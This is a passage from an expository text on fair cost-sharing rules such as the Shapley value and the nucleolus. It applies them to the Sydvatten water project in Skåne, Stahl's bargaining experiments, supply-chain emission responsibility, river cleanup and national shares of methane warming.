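*Sharing Costs Fairly* (1981), from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, describes how several municipalities in Skåne, Sweden's southernmost region, formed a company called Sydvatten in the 1960s to plan their water supply. Sydvatten decided to bring water through an 80-kilometre tunnel from Lake Bolmen, outside the region. The tunnel made sense only if enough municipalities joined, which depended on what they would have to pay. The company divided the cost by population. Costs then escalated, demand grew more slowly than forecast and local sources turned out better than expected, so by 1981 the officials in charge were open to a different method.

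Young and colleagues divided the cost of a system they designed to meet the extra demand forecast for 1980 from sources within the region: the lakes Vombsjön and Ringsjön, and groundwater. They left out the tunnel, which would bring no water until the late 1980s. Their figures therefore show how the methods divide realistic costs, but not what any municipality actually overpaid.

Eighteen municipalities can form 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 coalitions, and calculating their costs would mean finding the cheapest water system for each one. The study instead combined the municipalities into six groups, which can form only 63 coalitions. The groups were based on past associations, geography, existing pipelines and the natural routes for new ones. Costs here and below are in millions of Swedish kronor (Skr).

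| Group | Municipalities | Population in 1970 | Extra water needed (million m³ a year) | Stand-alone cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ängelholm, Höganäs, Klippan, Åstorp, Bjuv | 85,000 | 6.72 | 21.95 |
| H | Helsingborg, Landskrona, Svalöv, Eslöv | 176,300 | 8.23 | 17.08 |
| K | Kävlinge, Lomma | 26,800 | 3.75 | 10.91 |
| L | Lund | 69,000 | 3.53 | 15.88 |
| M | Malmö, Burlöv, Staffanstorp | 287,300 | 14.64 | 20.81 |
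| T | Trelleborg, Vellinge, Svedala | 59,500 | 6.21 | 21.98 |

Young and colleagues warn that dividing the cost among the groups first, and then within each group, may give different shares from a division among all 18 municipalities. Grouping also hides some objections. For example, a six-player cost function would not show whether Lomma could have done better with Lund than with Kävlinge.

### What each coalition would cost

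Young and colleagues added up the costs of pipes, pumps, electricity and water treatment for each coalition's cheapest combination of sources. A wider pipe costs more to buy but needs less pumping, so they calculated the diameter with the lowest combined cost for each stretch of the network. They spread the capital costs over 20 years at 6 percent interest. They had no detailed costs for the treatment steps at the lakes, so they estimated these from the data they had. Their formulas include economies of scale, so doubling the flow at Ringsjön, for example, raises the cost of treatment by only about 56 percent.

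For some coalitions, the cheapest plan was for the members to supply themselves separately. H and M, for example, would pay 37.89 together, which is the sum of their stand-alone costs. Lund is near both lakes but owns neither, so it pays a lot per cubic metre alone and would save a lot by joining a partner. Lund would add 7.92 to H's costs or 10.29 to M's. H is the cheaper partner because its system at Ringsjön has more spare capacity than M's at Vombsjön. A and T are far from both lakes and expensive for anyone to include.

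Young and colleagues had to decide which costs to include in the cost function. The pipes inside a town cost the same whoever supplies the water, so planners can bill the town for them as a direct cost and leave them out of the function. But some towns have to pump incoming water up to a reservoir before distributing it. How much pumping they need depends on the pressure at the end of the regional pipeline, and so perhaps on who built it. The researchers assumed that the pressure would be the same under every arrangement, which let them exclude the cost of distribution within the towns.

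Under the game-theoretic rules, including a truly direct cost only adds that amount to the town's own bill. Under SCRB, doing so can shift part of the common cost to other towns. This happens if the town values the project at less than its stand-alone cost, because including the direct cost raises its separable cost but not its valuation, which shrinks its remaining benefit.

### Seven divisions of one bill

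A joint system for all six groups would cost 83.82, against 108.61 for six separate systems. Young and colleagues divided the 83.82 in seven ways:

| Group | Population | Demand | SCRB | Shapley value | Nucleolus | Weak nucleolus | Proportional nucleolus | *Stand-alone cost* | *Separable cost* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.13 | 13.07 | 19.54 | 20.01 | 20.35 | 20.03 | 20.36 | 21.95 | 17.36 |
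| H | 21.00 | 16.01 | 13.28 | 10.71 | 12.06 | 12.52 | 12.46 | 17.08 | 9.85 |
| K | 3.19 | 7.30 | 5.62 | 6.61 | 5.00 | 3.94 | 3.52 | 10.91 | 0.82 |
| L | 8.22 | 6.87 | 10.90 | 10.37 | 8.61 | 9.07 | 8.67 | 15.88 | 6.40 |
| M | 34.22 | 28.48 | 16.66 | 16.94 | 18.32 | 18.54 | 18.82 | 20.81 | 12.89 |
| T | 7.07 | 12.08 | 17.82 | 19.18 | 19.49 | 19.71 | 19.99 | 21.98 | 14.06 |

The weak nucleolus measures a coalition's complaint by dividing its margin by its number of members. The proportional nucleolus compares what the coalition's members save in the joint project with what they could have saved by themselves.

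Dividing the cost by population charges M 34.22, although M could supply itself for 20.81. H would also pay less on its own. A pays 10.13 and T pays 7.07, far less than they add to the cost of serving the others, which is 17.36 for A and 14.06 for T. The method counts inhabitants but ignores that water is cheap to supply in populous Malmö and Helsingborg and expensive in A and T, which have few inhabitants. Dividing by demand reduces M's charge to 28.48, still far more than M would pay alone.

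SCRB charges each group less than its stand-alone cost, but it charges some coalitions more than they would pay to supply themselves. H, K and L could supply themselves for 27.26, and SCRB charges them 29.80. The method uses only 13 of the 63 costs: the six stand-alone costs, the six costs of serving all groups but one, and the total. It therefore doesn't account for how M and T interact. Adding M to the other five groups costs 12.89 and adding T costs 14.06, but adding both to the other four groups costs 34.87, because each costs less to add once the other has joined. SCRB charges M and T 34.48 together, slightly less than the cost they add.

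The Shapley value uses all 63 costs but still charges H, K and L 27.69, which is 0.43 more than their stand-alone cost. This means A, M and T pay 0.43 less than they add to the cost of serving H, K and L. Young and colleagues note that this form of the objection applies even when cooperation is compulsory.

The runway's cost function was concave, which ruled out this conflict, but the water system's is not. Adding A to H raises the cost by 17.61, while adding A to H, K and L raises it by 21.69, probably because K and L have already taken up cheap capacity at Ringsjön.

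The 0.43 excess deserves little weight, because it would disappear if the study had underestimated the cost of a system for H, K and L by as little as 2 percent. The excess under SCRB is about six times as large, and under the population rule M would pay 64 percent more than its stand-alone cost.

### An overrun of four million

Municipalities usually agree on a rule before construction starts, when nobody knows the final bill. Young and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the joint system cost 87.82 instead of 83.82 and all other costs stayed the same. This could happen if the overrun affected something that only the full system needs, such as a large transfer of water between river basins. The charges would change as follows:

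| Method | A | H | K | L | M | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRB | +1.88 | +0.91 | −0.16 | +0.07 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Shapley value | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Nucleolus | +0.41 | +1.19 | −0.49 | +1.19 | +0.84 | +0.84 |
| Weak nucleolus | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Proportional nucleolus | +0.25 | +0.74 | +1.20 | +1.17 | +0.32 | +0.32 |

Under both SCRB and the nucleolus, K pays less because the project went over budget. Under SCRB, K paid its separable cost of 0.82 plus about 4.8 of the unallocated cost before the overrun. The overrun raises every group's separable cost by 4, which brings K's to 4.82, but it reduces the unallocated cost from 22.44 to 2.44. K's share of the unallocated cost drops to 0.64, so its bill falls from 5.62 to 5.46.

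Before the overrun, the coalitions with the smallest margin under the nucleolus are A alone, H with K and L, and M with T. Separately, these three would pay a total of 88.62, which is 4.80 more than the joint system costs, and the nucleolus gives each of them a third of the difference. After the overrun, the core is empty. H now adds 13.85 to the cost of serving the other five groups, K adds 4.82 and L adds 10.40. These amounts total 29.07, but H, K and L could supply themselves together for 27.26, so no division can satisfy everyone.

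The nucleolus now has to minimize the largest overcharge, meaning the amount a coalition pays above its stand-alone cost. The largest overcharges fall on different coalitions than before: A, H and L together, and the three coalitions of five that leave out A, H or L. These overcharges determine what A, H and L pay. K's charge is then set at 4.51, down from 5.00, to balance two smaller overcharges, one on H, K and L together and the other on the five groups other than K.

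The perverse result does not require an empty core. With an overrun small enough to leave the core non-empty, the same calculation still lowers K's charge by about 0.11 for every million added to the total.

Under the Shapley value each group pays a sixth of the overrun, because only the last group to arrive pays for it and each group arrives last in a sixth of all orders. Young and colleagues doubt that this is fair to groups with small stakes in the project. They prefer to divide an overrun in proportion to what each group saves by taking part, as the proportional nucleolus does. Under the proportional nucleolus, K, which saves the most (7.39), pays 1.20 of the overrun, while A, which saves 1.59, pays 0.25.

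### Monotonicity and the core

A rule is monotonic in the total cost if nobody's charge falls when the total cost rises and all other costs stay the same. The proportional nucleolus meets this condition and also stays in the core whenever the core is not empty. A stricter condition, coalitional monotonicity, requires that a player not pay less when any coalitions that include that player become more expensive and no other cost changes.

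Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, proved that with five or more players no rule can always choose a division in the core and also be coalitionally monotonic. Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extended the result to four players. For three players, they found infinitely many rules that meet both conditions.

The proof needs only two cost functions, each with a single division in its core. In the following pair, five players can use the plants listed below, and any other coalition uses the cheapest combination of plants that serves its members.

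| Players the plant serves | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 12 |
| All five | 11 | 12 |

Each player appears three times in the first five rows, so the payments in those rows add up to three times the total, or 33. The limits on those payments also add up to 33, so in the core every coalition in those rows must pay exactly its limit. Only one division does this, and it charges players 1 to 5 the amounts 0, 1, 2, 7 and 1. After the change, both sums are 36, and the only division in the core is 3, 0, 0, 6 and 3. Player 4 now pays 6 instead of 7, even though every coalition whose cost has risen includes player 4. Any rule that always chooses a division in the core must lower player 4's payment in this way.

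If the two columns are reversed, player 4 helps to lower the cost of its coalitions but has to pay more. Any rule that always stays in the core could penalize an AI company in the same way for making its models safer. The Shapley value never does this, but it is sometimes outside the core, as it was in Skåne. The theorem applies to rules that must work for every cost function with a non-empty core, so it doesn't rule out a rule being both monotonic and in the core in special cases. When costs are concave, as on the runway, the Shapley value is both.

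### Whether there is a best method

Young and colleagues conclude that there is no single best method, although SCRB "may be one of the worst". They would even prefer a simple proportional division to SCRB if the criterion seems fair and nobody disputes the numbers. Of the game-theoretic rules, they think the proportional nucleolus deserves serious consideration. Tijs and Driessen also believe theory can't settle the choice, because game theorists can list the properties of each method, but the participants or an arbitrator must decide which matter most.

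The evidence against SCRB is strong. The method fails both the coalition test and the overrun test, and its failure for H, K and L is too large to dismiss as an error in the estimates. The case for the proportional nucleolus is weaker. That method passes most of the tests, but for the three imaginary towns it gives the whole saving of 1.6 to B, the town in the middle, and nothing to A or C. The nucleolus and the Shapley value give each town part of the saving.

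Population is the hardest method to judge, because it produces the worst division in the table but is the one Sydvatten used. Young and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the other methods depend on forecasts of demand and cost that may be unreliable for a long-term investment. Anyone can check a census, whereas a municipality with an interest in the result could challenge any of the 63 estimated costs. That is a good reason to prefer a simple rule when the estimates are poor, but it does not justify charging group M 13 million more than its stand-alone cost. A cap could prevent that with just one estimate per group.

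### Water planners bargain over the costs

A division might also be fair if informed people would agree on it. *A Gaming Experiment on Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Stahl 1980) tested the formulas against real negotiations. On 27 November 1979, six Swedish planners, most of whom worked on water supply, met in Skåne and drew lots for the roles of the six groups. Each planner received one krona in cash for every million of their group's stand-alone cost and could keep whatever was left after paying an agreed share. They knew the cost of every coalition but had no population or demand figures, and nobody told them about the formulas. A coalition became final if it lasted ten minutes.

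M and T reached a deal in three minutes and split their saving equally. H, K and L took eight minutes. H suggested that each pay about 9, but K would then have saved less than 2. They also rejected an equal split of the savings, under which H would have paid 11.54 and K only 5.37. They finally divided their cost in proportion to their stand-alone costs, so H paid 10.53, K 6.82 and L 9.91.

A then asked to join H, K and L, but they were reluctant. The larger group would have saved 0.26, worth about six US cents in the game, and one planner said that real municipalities would not enlarge a group for so little. Stahl allowed some extra time, but the game still ended with A alone.

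The six groups thus left 4.80 million unsaved. In the cost table, A saves 0.26 million by joining H, K and L, and nothing by joining M and T. The coalition of H, K and L saves 0.21 million by merging with the coalition of M and T. Almost all of the 4.80 million appears only if everyone joins at once, so people who build coalitions step by step can easily miss it. The Shapley value and the nucleolus divide costs on the assumption that the whole group will form.

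### Young scientists bargain over the same costs

In *Cost Allocation in Water Resources*, Stahl (1981) describes running the game three more times at IIASA, mainly with participants in its summer programme for young scientists. This time all the players first heard a lecture of about an hour on the formulas. In groups 1 and 2, each player also received a one-page "consultant's report" supporting a formula, usually one that suited the player's municipality. H's report, for example, supported the Shapley value and M's supported SCRB. Players in groups 1 and 3 earned money in proportion to their savings, while in group 2 only the best negotiator won a prize. Group 3 had no reports but had to agree on how to divide two totals, 83.82 and 87.82.

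All three groups reached an agreement that included all six players, after 79, 59 and 77 minutes. In each group, H, K and L formed one coalition and M and T formed another before A joined. The table below compares the results with the formulas. Each entry adds up the six players' differences between the cost a formula assigns them and the amount they agreed to pay, so a lower number means a closer match.

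| Formula | Planners, 1979 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6.08 | 4.80 | 5.32 |
| Nucleolus | 7.85 | 5.39 | 3.09 |
| Weak nucleolus | 8.79 | 6.83 | 3.85 |
| Proportional nucleolus | 8.66 | 7.82 | 4.84 |
| SCRB | 12.28 | 10.36 | 9.28 |
| Demand | 35.45 | 35.65 | 35.73 |
| Population | 55.93 | 55.07 | 51.91 |

In group 1 the Shapley value also came closest. The planners paid 88.62 in total, while the formulas divide 83.82, so no formula could score below 4.80 in the planners' column. The poor scores for population and demand are weak evidence about real municipalities, because any player could refuse a deal and pay its stand-alone cost, so M would never have had to pay 34.22.

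The Shapley value's success was also modest. A few hours before the planners met, Stahl wrote down a guess based on earlier experiments, and it scored 5.69, slightly better than the Shapley value. No group settled on the exact Shapley charges. The groups formed small coalitions, merged them and divided the gains at each step, which loosely resembles the story of players arriving one after another.

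Small differences in the bargaining also had large effects. In group 1, A pointed out that it was the only player that could block the final agreement alone, and it saved 3.3. In group 2, A saved only 0.93, because the players divided the last savings in proportion to stand-alone costs and ignored what the others had already gained. K paid 6.29 in group 2 and 4.67 in group 3, mainly because H, K and L had first divided their savings differently. The gap between A's two savings is about seven times the gap between the Shapley value and the nucleolus for A. Bargaining therefore seems a poor way to decide which of those two rules is fairer.

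The consultants' reports had no visible effect, and players read them only briefly at the start. The lecture may have mattered more. All three agreements on how to divide the 83.82 were in the core, whereas players in earlier games, who were Italian planners and Swedish doctoral students, had settled outside it. Stahl suspects that the players remembered the lecture's simple idea that nobody should pay less than they add to the cost. In group 2, for example, H paid exactly its separable cost of 9.85.

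Stahl therefore proposed giving negotiators a table with each party's separable cost as the lowest reasonable payment and its stand-alone cost as the highest. This table needs only 13 of the 63 costs. For K, however, the range would run from 0.82 to 10.91, so the parties would still have to do most of the bargaining.

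## Supply-chain emissions: responsibility shared along a chain

The planners in Skåne bargained over costs that engineers had estimated for 63 coalitions. For a supply chain's greenhouse gas emissions, a few measured quantities are enough to calculate the whole cost function, but only after someone has decided which firms are responsible for which emissions. In the example below, that decision changes the shares far more than the choice between the Shapley value and the nucleolus does.

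### Why the reports add up to too much

Many companies report their emissions under the GHG Protocol, a set of accounting standards that sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company's own sites and vehicles emit. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, from a supplier's mine to a customer's use of the product. One firm's scope 1 emissions are therefore another firm's scope 3 emissions, and the same tonne appears in several reports.

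In a hypothetical chain of three firms, extracting the raw material for a batch of goods emits 60 tonnes, manufacturing emits 30 and retailing emits 10, so the batch emits 100 tonnes. If each firm reports its own process and everything upstream of it, the extractor reports 60, the manufacturer 90 and the retailer 100. The reports total 250, because they count the extraction three times and the manufacturing twice. If the firms also reported what happens downstream, each would report 100 and the total would be 300.

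The overlap does no harm to a retailer that only wants to know where its emissions arise, but it becomes a problem when somebody adds up the reports or bases a charge on them. GHG Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* objects to the idea behind scope 3 itself. Many actions influence every unit of indirect emissions, and chains of influence have no natural end, so in principle a company could report any emission anywhere in the world. As more companies become responsible for the same tonne, each is less accountable for it. Actual reports cover far less, but people have chosen where to draw the boundary. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) lists this boundary among the topics under revision, and its *Consolidated Standard Development Plan* (2026) would combine the separate standards into one.

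A scheme for charging the firms needs shares that add up to 100. Charging each firm for its own process, which gives shares of 60, 30 and 10, and scaling the three reports down by the same factor, which gives 24, 36 and 40, both meet this requirement. Under scaling, however, if the retailer's own emissions rose from 10 to 20, the extractor's share would rise from 24 to 25.4, even though the extractor isn't responsible for retailing and its own emissions haven't changed.

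### A cost function made from responsibilities

Gopalakrishnan, Granot and colleagues (2021), in *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains*, proposed a scheme without this defect. It is meant for chains with a leader, such as Walmart, that wants its suppliers to pollute less. They note that the supply chains of the 2,500 largest corporations account for more than a fifth of global emissions. The model starts with a list of processes, the emissions of each, and the firms directly or indirectly responsible for it. The cost of a coalition is the total emissions of all processes for which at least one member is responsible, with each process counted once.

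In the example, the stand-alone cost is 60 for the extractor, 90 for the manufacturer and 100 for the retailer. A coalition's cost is the highest stand-alone cost among its members, so the extractor and manufacturer together have a cost of 90, and any coalition that includes the retailer has a cost of 100. The costs are the same as for three aircraft that share a runway and would separately need runways costing 60, 90 and 100.

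Stand-alone costs mean something different here than in the airport example. An aircraft that needs a runway costing 60 would cause that cost even if it were the only one at the airport. A retailer without a manufacturer or an extractor would have nothing to sell, so it wouldn't emit 100 tonnes. Its stand-alone cost is the emissions it would be responsible for if nobody else could be held responsible. A coalition that objects to being assigned more than its stand-alone cost is therefore objecting to its share of the blame, and the objection is convincing only if the coalition accepts the list of responsibilities.

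Sosic, Cui and colleagues proved in *Allocation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Supply Chains* that the core of this game is never empty. Suppose the emissions from each process are assigned entirely to any one of the firms responsible for it. A coalition is then assigned only emissions from processes that its members are responsible for, so its total can't exceed its stand-alone cost. Assigning every process to the firm that runs it is one such division, and assigning all 100 tonnes to the retailer is another. Both are corners of the core, and Sosic and colleagues found that some divisions used in practice are corners too. The core is therefore very large. It allows the retailer any share from 10 to 100 tonnes, which leaves almost all of the dispute unresolved.

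The Shapley value picks one division from this range. It splits the emissions of each process equally among the firms responsible for it:

share of firm i = sum, over every process for which i is responsible, of emissions of the process ÷ number of firms responsible for it.

| Process | Emissions | Extractor | Manufacturer | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Manufacture | 30 | – | 15 | 15 |
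| Retail | 10 | – | – | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 35 | 45 |

The formula works for branching networks as well as single chains, and it can be computed without listing every coalition. The cost function is concave, as in the runway problem, because a firm never adds more new processes to a larger coalition than to a smaller one within it. The division therefore always lies in the core.

A merger can lower the partners' joint bill here too. If the manufacturer bought the extractor, the merged firm would pay 45, which is 10 less than the two firms paid separately, although the chain would emit as much as before.

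### Incentives to cut emissions

A carbon tax, or a carbon price that a company charges internally, turns these shares into money. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues assume that one of the two is in place and that each firm keeps its costs of cutting emissions private. Depending on these hidden costs, a scheme could leave pollution far from the level that would be best for society. They prove that the Shapley value makes the largest possible gap as small as it can be among all schemes whose shares add up to the true total.

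A simplified case shows why an equal split does well by this standard. Suppose that the tax is £90 a tonne and that only one of the three firms can reduce the 60 tonnes from extraction. The regulator doesn't know whether it is the extractor, who could use better machinery, the manufacturer, who could choose a design that needs less material, or the retailer, who could pay for the machinery. The first tonne costs about £3 to avoid, the tenth £30 and the thirtieth £90, so the best reduction is 30 tonnes. A firm that bears a third of the charge saves £30 for each tonne avoided, so it stops after 10 tonnes, 20 short of the best reduction, whichever firm it is. If the split were 60, 20 and 20 percent and only a firm with a 20 percent share could act, it would save £18 a tonne and stop after 6. Charging everything to the extractor would achieve the full 30 tonnes if the extractor were the firm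 able to act, but otherwise there would be no reduction.

The theorem is a worst-case guarantee, so it matters less when people know which firms can cut emissions. If only the extractor's machines can be improved, an ordinary tax on the extractor does better than the Shapley value, which weakens its incentive by two thirds. Double counting can also preserve the full incentive. If each firm paid £90 for every tonne in its own report, any firm able to make a cut would have the full incentive to make it. The chain would pay tax on 250 tonnes while emitting 100, but a regulator could return the excess as a fixed sum that didn't depend on what the firms emit. The shares would then no longer measure anybody's responsibility. A scheme that adds up to the true total therefore gives up some of the incentive so that each firm can recognise its bill as its own.

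Sharing responsibility also gives every firm in the chain an incentive to under-report emissions. *Responsibility for carbon emissions in supply chains*, which draws on a survey and interviews with sustainability experts, treats both under-reporting and double counting as practical problems. If the extractor declared 40 tonnes instead of 60, the Shapley shares would fall to 13.3, 28.3 and 38.3. Each firm would save 6.7, including the manufacturer and retailer, who are often the best placed to notice the error. If the extractor alone paid for extraction, its customers would not directly save any tax from the under-reporting.

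### The nucleolus and Canadian pipelines

Double counting became a practical question for Canadian regulators in 2016, when the federal government pledged to consider upstream emissions in its assessments of fossil-fuel projects. That November, the Government of Canada's *Review of Related Upstream Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates* (2016) covered the proposed expansion of the Trans Mountain pipeline. The choice of which emissions to count matters greatly for a pipeline because its own emissions are minor (Ivey Energy Centre, 2020). Critics object mainly to the extra extraction and burning of fuel that a new pipeline might encourage.

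*Consistent Allocation of Emission Responsibility in Fossil Fuel Supply Chains* (Gopalakrishnan, Granot and Granot, 2021) considers two ways a government could use an upstream emissions figure. It could reject projects above a threshold, or it could make the firm offset the emissions attributed to it. Double counting would distort both uses. In the three-firm chain, a 50-tonne threshold would reject all three firms based on their separate reports, but none based on their Shapley shares. An offset rule based on the reports would require 250 tonnes of offsets for 100 tonnes of emissions. Even when emissions are divided among firms, a threshold is hard to set, because a long chain of small companies could pass where one integrated company with the same emissions would fail.

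They propose the nucleolus instead of the Shapley value. In the example, where each firm is responsible for its own process and those upstream, the nucleolus charges the extractor 30 tonnes, the manufacturer 30 and the retailer 40. The extractor keeps half of its 60 tonnes and passes the other half down the chain. The manufacturer adds its own 30 to the 30 it receives, keeps half of the sum and passes on the rest. The retailer keeps the 30 it receives and adds its own 10. This halving doesn't work for every chain. If manufacturing emitted only 20 tonnes, the extractor's charge would be 26.7 instead of 30, because under the nucleolus one firm's emissions can affect another's charge, as with the needs of aircraft.

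Their main argument for the nucleolus is consistency, which matters when a chain crosses legal borders. Suppose the retailer's authority settles first and assigns it the nucleolus amount of 40 tonnes. A second authority must then divide the remaining 60 tonnes between the other two firms. In the usual version of the test, each firm's new stand-alone amount is the lower of two figures: the tonnes it answers for alone, and the tonnes it and the retailer answer for together minus the retailer's 40. This is 60 tonnes for both the extractor and the manufacturer, so each gets 30, as before.

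The Shapley value fails this test. After the retailer has paid 45, the other two firms must divide the remaining 55 tonnes, and each has a stand-alone cost of 55. The second authority would therefore charge them 27.5 each instead of 20 and 35, which would give the extractor good reason to dispute which authority went first. The Shapley value passes another version of the test that treats the departed firm's payment differently, so this objection is only as strong as the case for using this version.

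Gopalakrishnan, Granot and Granot also found a fast method of calculating the nucleolus, and two policies that would lead firms to it. Both policies are easy to state and verify. When they govern the firms' dealings, the nucleolus is the only outcome that far-sighted firms would reach, and no group of firms could then do better by changing its behaviour together. This is an advantage over a formula that a regulator must impose.

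They also prove minimum guarantees for the incentives to adopt cleaner technology, on the assumption that the emissions charged to a firm and the resulting penalties don't affect revenue from its main business. That may not hold for a firm that passes a penalty on to its customers and loses some of them. In the example, neither rule gives the better incentive to everyone. The table shows how much a firm's own charge falls when it cuts 10 tonnes from its own process:

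| Firm that cuts 10 tonnes | Each pays for its own process | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | 10 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Manufacturer | 10 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Retailer | 10 | 10 | 10 |

### Who answers for whom

All of these shares assume that a firm is responsible for upstream emissions, but neither the Shapley value nor the nucleolus requires that assumption. *Pollution responsibility allocation in supply networks* (Ciardiello, Genovese and Simpson, 2019) offers companies a choice of three allocation rules and applies the approach to a network that makes construction materials. *Sharing a Polluted River Network* (Dong, Ni and Wang, 2012) works out in full what three such principles of responsibility imply for towns or countries that must pay to clean a river.

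Under local responsibility, each party pays for its own stretch of the river. This follows a doctrine from international disputes that a state has absolute sovereignty over the part of a river basin in its territory. A rival doctrine holds that a state must not alter natural conditions at home to a neighbour's disadvantage. Dong and colleagues derive two opposite principles from this rival doctrine. Under the first, a party is also responsible for the stretches downstream of it, because its pollution flows there. Under the second, it is also responsible for the stretches upstream. They argue for the second on the grounds that a well-known method of sharing scarce water favours downstream users, who should accept matching duties.

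Each principle produces its own cost function, and each cost function has its own Shapley value. Applied to the supply chain, with the emissions unchanged, they give these shares:

| Each firm answers for | Extractor | Manufacturer | Retailer | Sum of separate reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own process | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Its own process and those upstream | 20 | 35 | 45 | 250 |
| Its own process and those downstream | 78.3 | 18.3 | 3.3 | 150 |

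The retailer pays 45 under one principle and 3.3 under another, whereas replacing the Shapley value with the nucleolus only lowered its charge from 45 to 40. The allocations in all three rows lie in the core of their own game and follow from attractive conditions. For upstream responsibility, for example, Dong and colleagues prove that the Shapley value is the only rule that is additive, covers the full cost, never charges a party for an unconnected branch, ignores costs downstream of a party when setting its charge, and divides the cost of any stretch equally among the party located there and everyone below it. But the last two conditions already assume upstream responsibility. Someone who thinks suppliers should answer for their customers would reject them, and there is no mathematical way to show that this person is wrong.

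Upstream responsibility has a causal basis in a supply chain that it lacks on a river, because a retailer's orders are part of the reason that the mine operates. Towns downstream don't dirty the water above them, so charging them for that pollution has to be justified by the benefits they receive. Downstream responsibility is easier to defend when a supplier knows how customers will use its product. The same issue arises between an AI developer and the deployers that build on its models.

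Dong and colleagues applied their formulas to Baiyangdian, a lake in northern China, where a clean-up project included 13 wastewater treatment plants upstream. The figures for two places, Li and Liushi, show how much the division of costs depends on the principle used. The plant at Li cost US$9 million and stood upstream of the one at Liushi, which cost US$7 million.

| Place | Its own costs only | Its own and upstream costs | Its own and downstream costs |
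|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 9 | 3 | 15.3 |
| Liushi | 7 | 9.2 | 6.3 |

The work at the lake cost 56 million. If every place is responsible for what lies downstream, the lake area and the 13 places above it split this sum equally, so the lake area pays only 4 million. Under the other two principles it pays all 56 million. Dong and colleagues estimate that half the pollution came from upstream and half from the more than 200,000 people living in and around the lake's wetlands, and neither result fits this estimate. They regard their two extreme methods as bounds and suggest a compromise weighted by emissions, population, distance or willingness to pay.

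Data can sometimes narrow the choice of weights. *Sharing the costs of cleaning a river* shows that even when nobody knows how much waste passes from one region of a river to the next, the clean-up costs in each region limit how much each can be responsible for. In a supply chain, purchase records could narrow the choice in a similar way. If the manufacturer bought only half of the extractor's output, a regulator would have a reason to hold it responsible for 30 tonnes of extraction rather than 60.

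Responsibility can also be weighted by distance along the chain. The Shapley value charges a retailer as much for a tonne emitted five steps away as for one emitted by its immediate supplier, provided that equally many firms share responsibility for each. In *Network-based allocation of responsibility for greenhouse gas emissions*, Van den Ende, Mandel and Rusinowska (2025) derive a rule that discounts indirect emissions by a constant factor at every step and still avoids double counting. They derive it from conditions that they consider consistent with legal ideas of responsibility. Charging emitters only for their direct emissions and charging consumers for all emissions produced on their behalf are both special cases of this rule.

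However, someone has to choose the factor. Van den Ende and colleagues varied it for countries and for sectors of the US economy. Giving indirect emissions more weight lowered the responsibility of those that mainly produce emissions and raised the responsibility of those that mainly consume them. For a third group, in the middle of the network, responsibility could rise over part of the factor's range and fall over the rest.

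## National shares of global warming: when separate contributions do not add up

In the supply chain, a tonne of emissions counted the same whoever emitted it, and the dispute was over who was responsible for it. The warming that emissions cause is harder to divide, because the effect of one country's emissions can depend on what other countries emit. Brazil ran into this problem in 1997, when it proposed linking each country's emissions target to the warming that country had already caused. The proposal met political opposition and also lacked an agreed method for calculating the shares.

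The calculation later turned out to be simple for carbon dioxide, because warming rises nearly in proportion to the total amount emitted over time. A country with 5 percent of cumulative emissions has caused about 5 percent of the warming from carbon dioxide. Methane doesn't follow this rule, and it accounts for about 0.5 °C of warming, or 30 percent of the total from all greenhouse gases (Wheatley 2025, *Methane and the Warming Blame Game*).

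### Each extra tonne of methane warms less

Methane absorbs heat radiation only at certain wavelengths. The more methane the air already contains, the less radiation at those wavelengths remains for an extra tonne to absorb. The warming effect therefore grows only with the square root of the concentration.

Set today's concentration at 100, which makes the concentration in 1850 about 42. Suppose region A added 40 of the 58 units since then and region B added 18. Their joint effect is proportional to √100 − √42, or 3.52. Without A it would be √60 − √42, or 1.27, so leave-one-out charges A the difference of 2.25. If A had been the only emitter, its effect would have been √82 − √42, or 2.57. As percentages of the joint effect, the shares are:

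| Method | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 64 | 27 | 91 |
| Stand-alone | 73 | 36 | 109 |
| Shapley value | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Leave-one-out treats each region as the last to arrive, with the other's methane already in the air, and leaves 9 percent of the warming unassigned. The stand-alone method, which Wheatley calls "leave-one-in", treats each region as the first to arrive and assigns 9 percent more than the total. Two regions can arrive in only two orders, so the Shapley value is the simple average of the two methods. It is also in the core because the cost function is concave, as it was for the runway.

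The gaps are wider when there are many small emitters. The first unit of methane adds 1/(2√42), or 0.077, to the effect, the last adds 1/(2√100), or 0.050, and the average over all 58 units is 0.061. A small emitter is equally likely to arrive at any stage of the rise, so its Shapley share per unit is close to that average. Its share is about 18 percent lower under leave-one-out and 27 percent higher under the stand-alone method.

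This example ignores timing. Methane lasts only about 12 years in the atmosphere, so a country's share depends on when it emitted as well as how much. In 2014, Matthews and colleagues divided methane's warming in proportion to cumulative methane emissions, which counts gas that left the air long ago toward a country's share. A climate model can account for both the timing and the square root.

### Fifteen players and 256 versions of the climate

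Two hundred countries would form too many coalitions to calculate, so Wheatley used 14 negotiating groups from the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate treaty, and added international aviation and shipping as a fifteenth player. Wheatley assigned each country that belongs to several groups to the smallest one. Brazil, for example, was counted with Argentina and Uruguay instead of in BASIC, which was left with China, India and South Africa.

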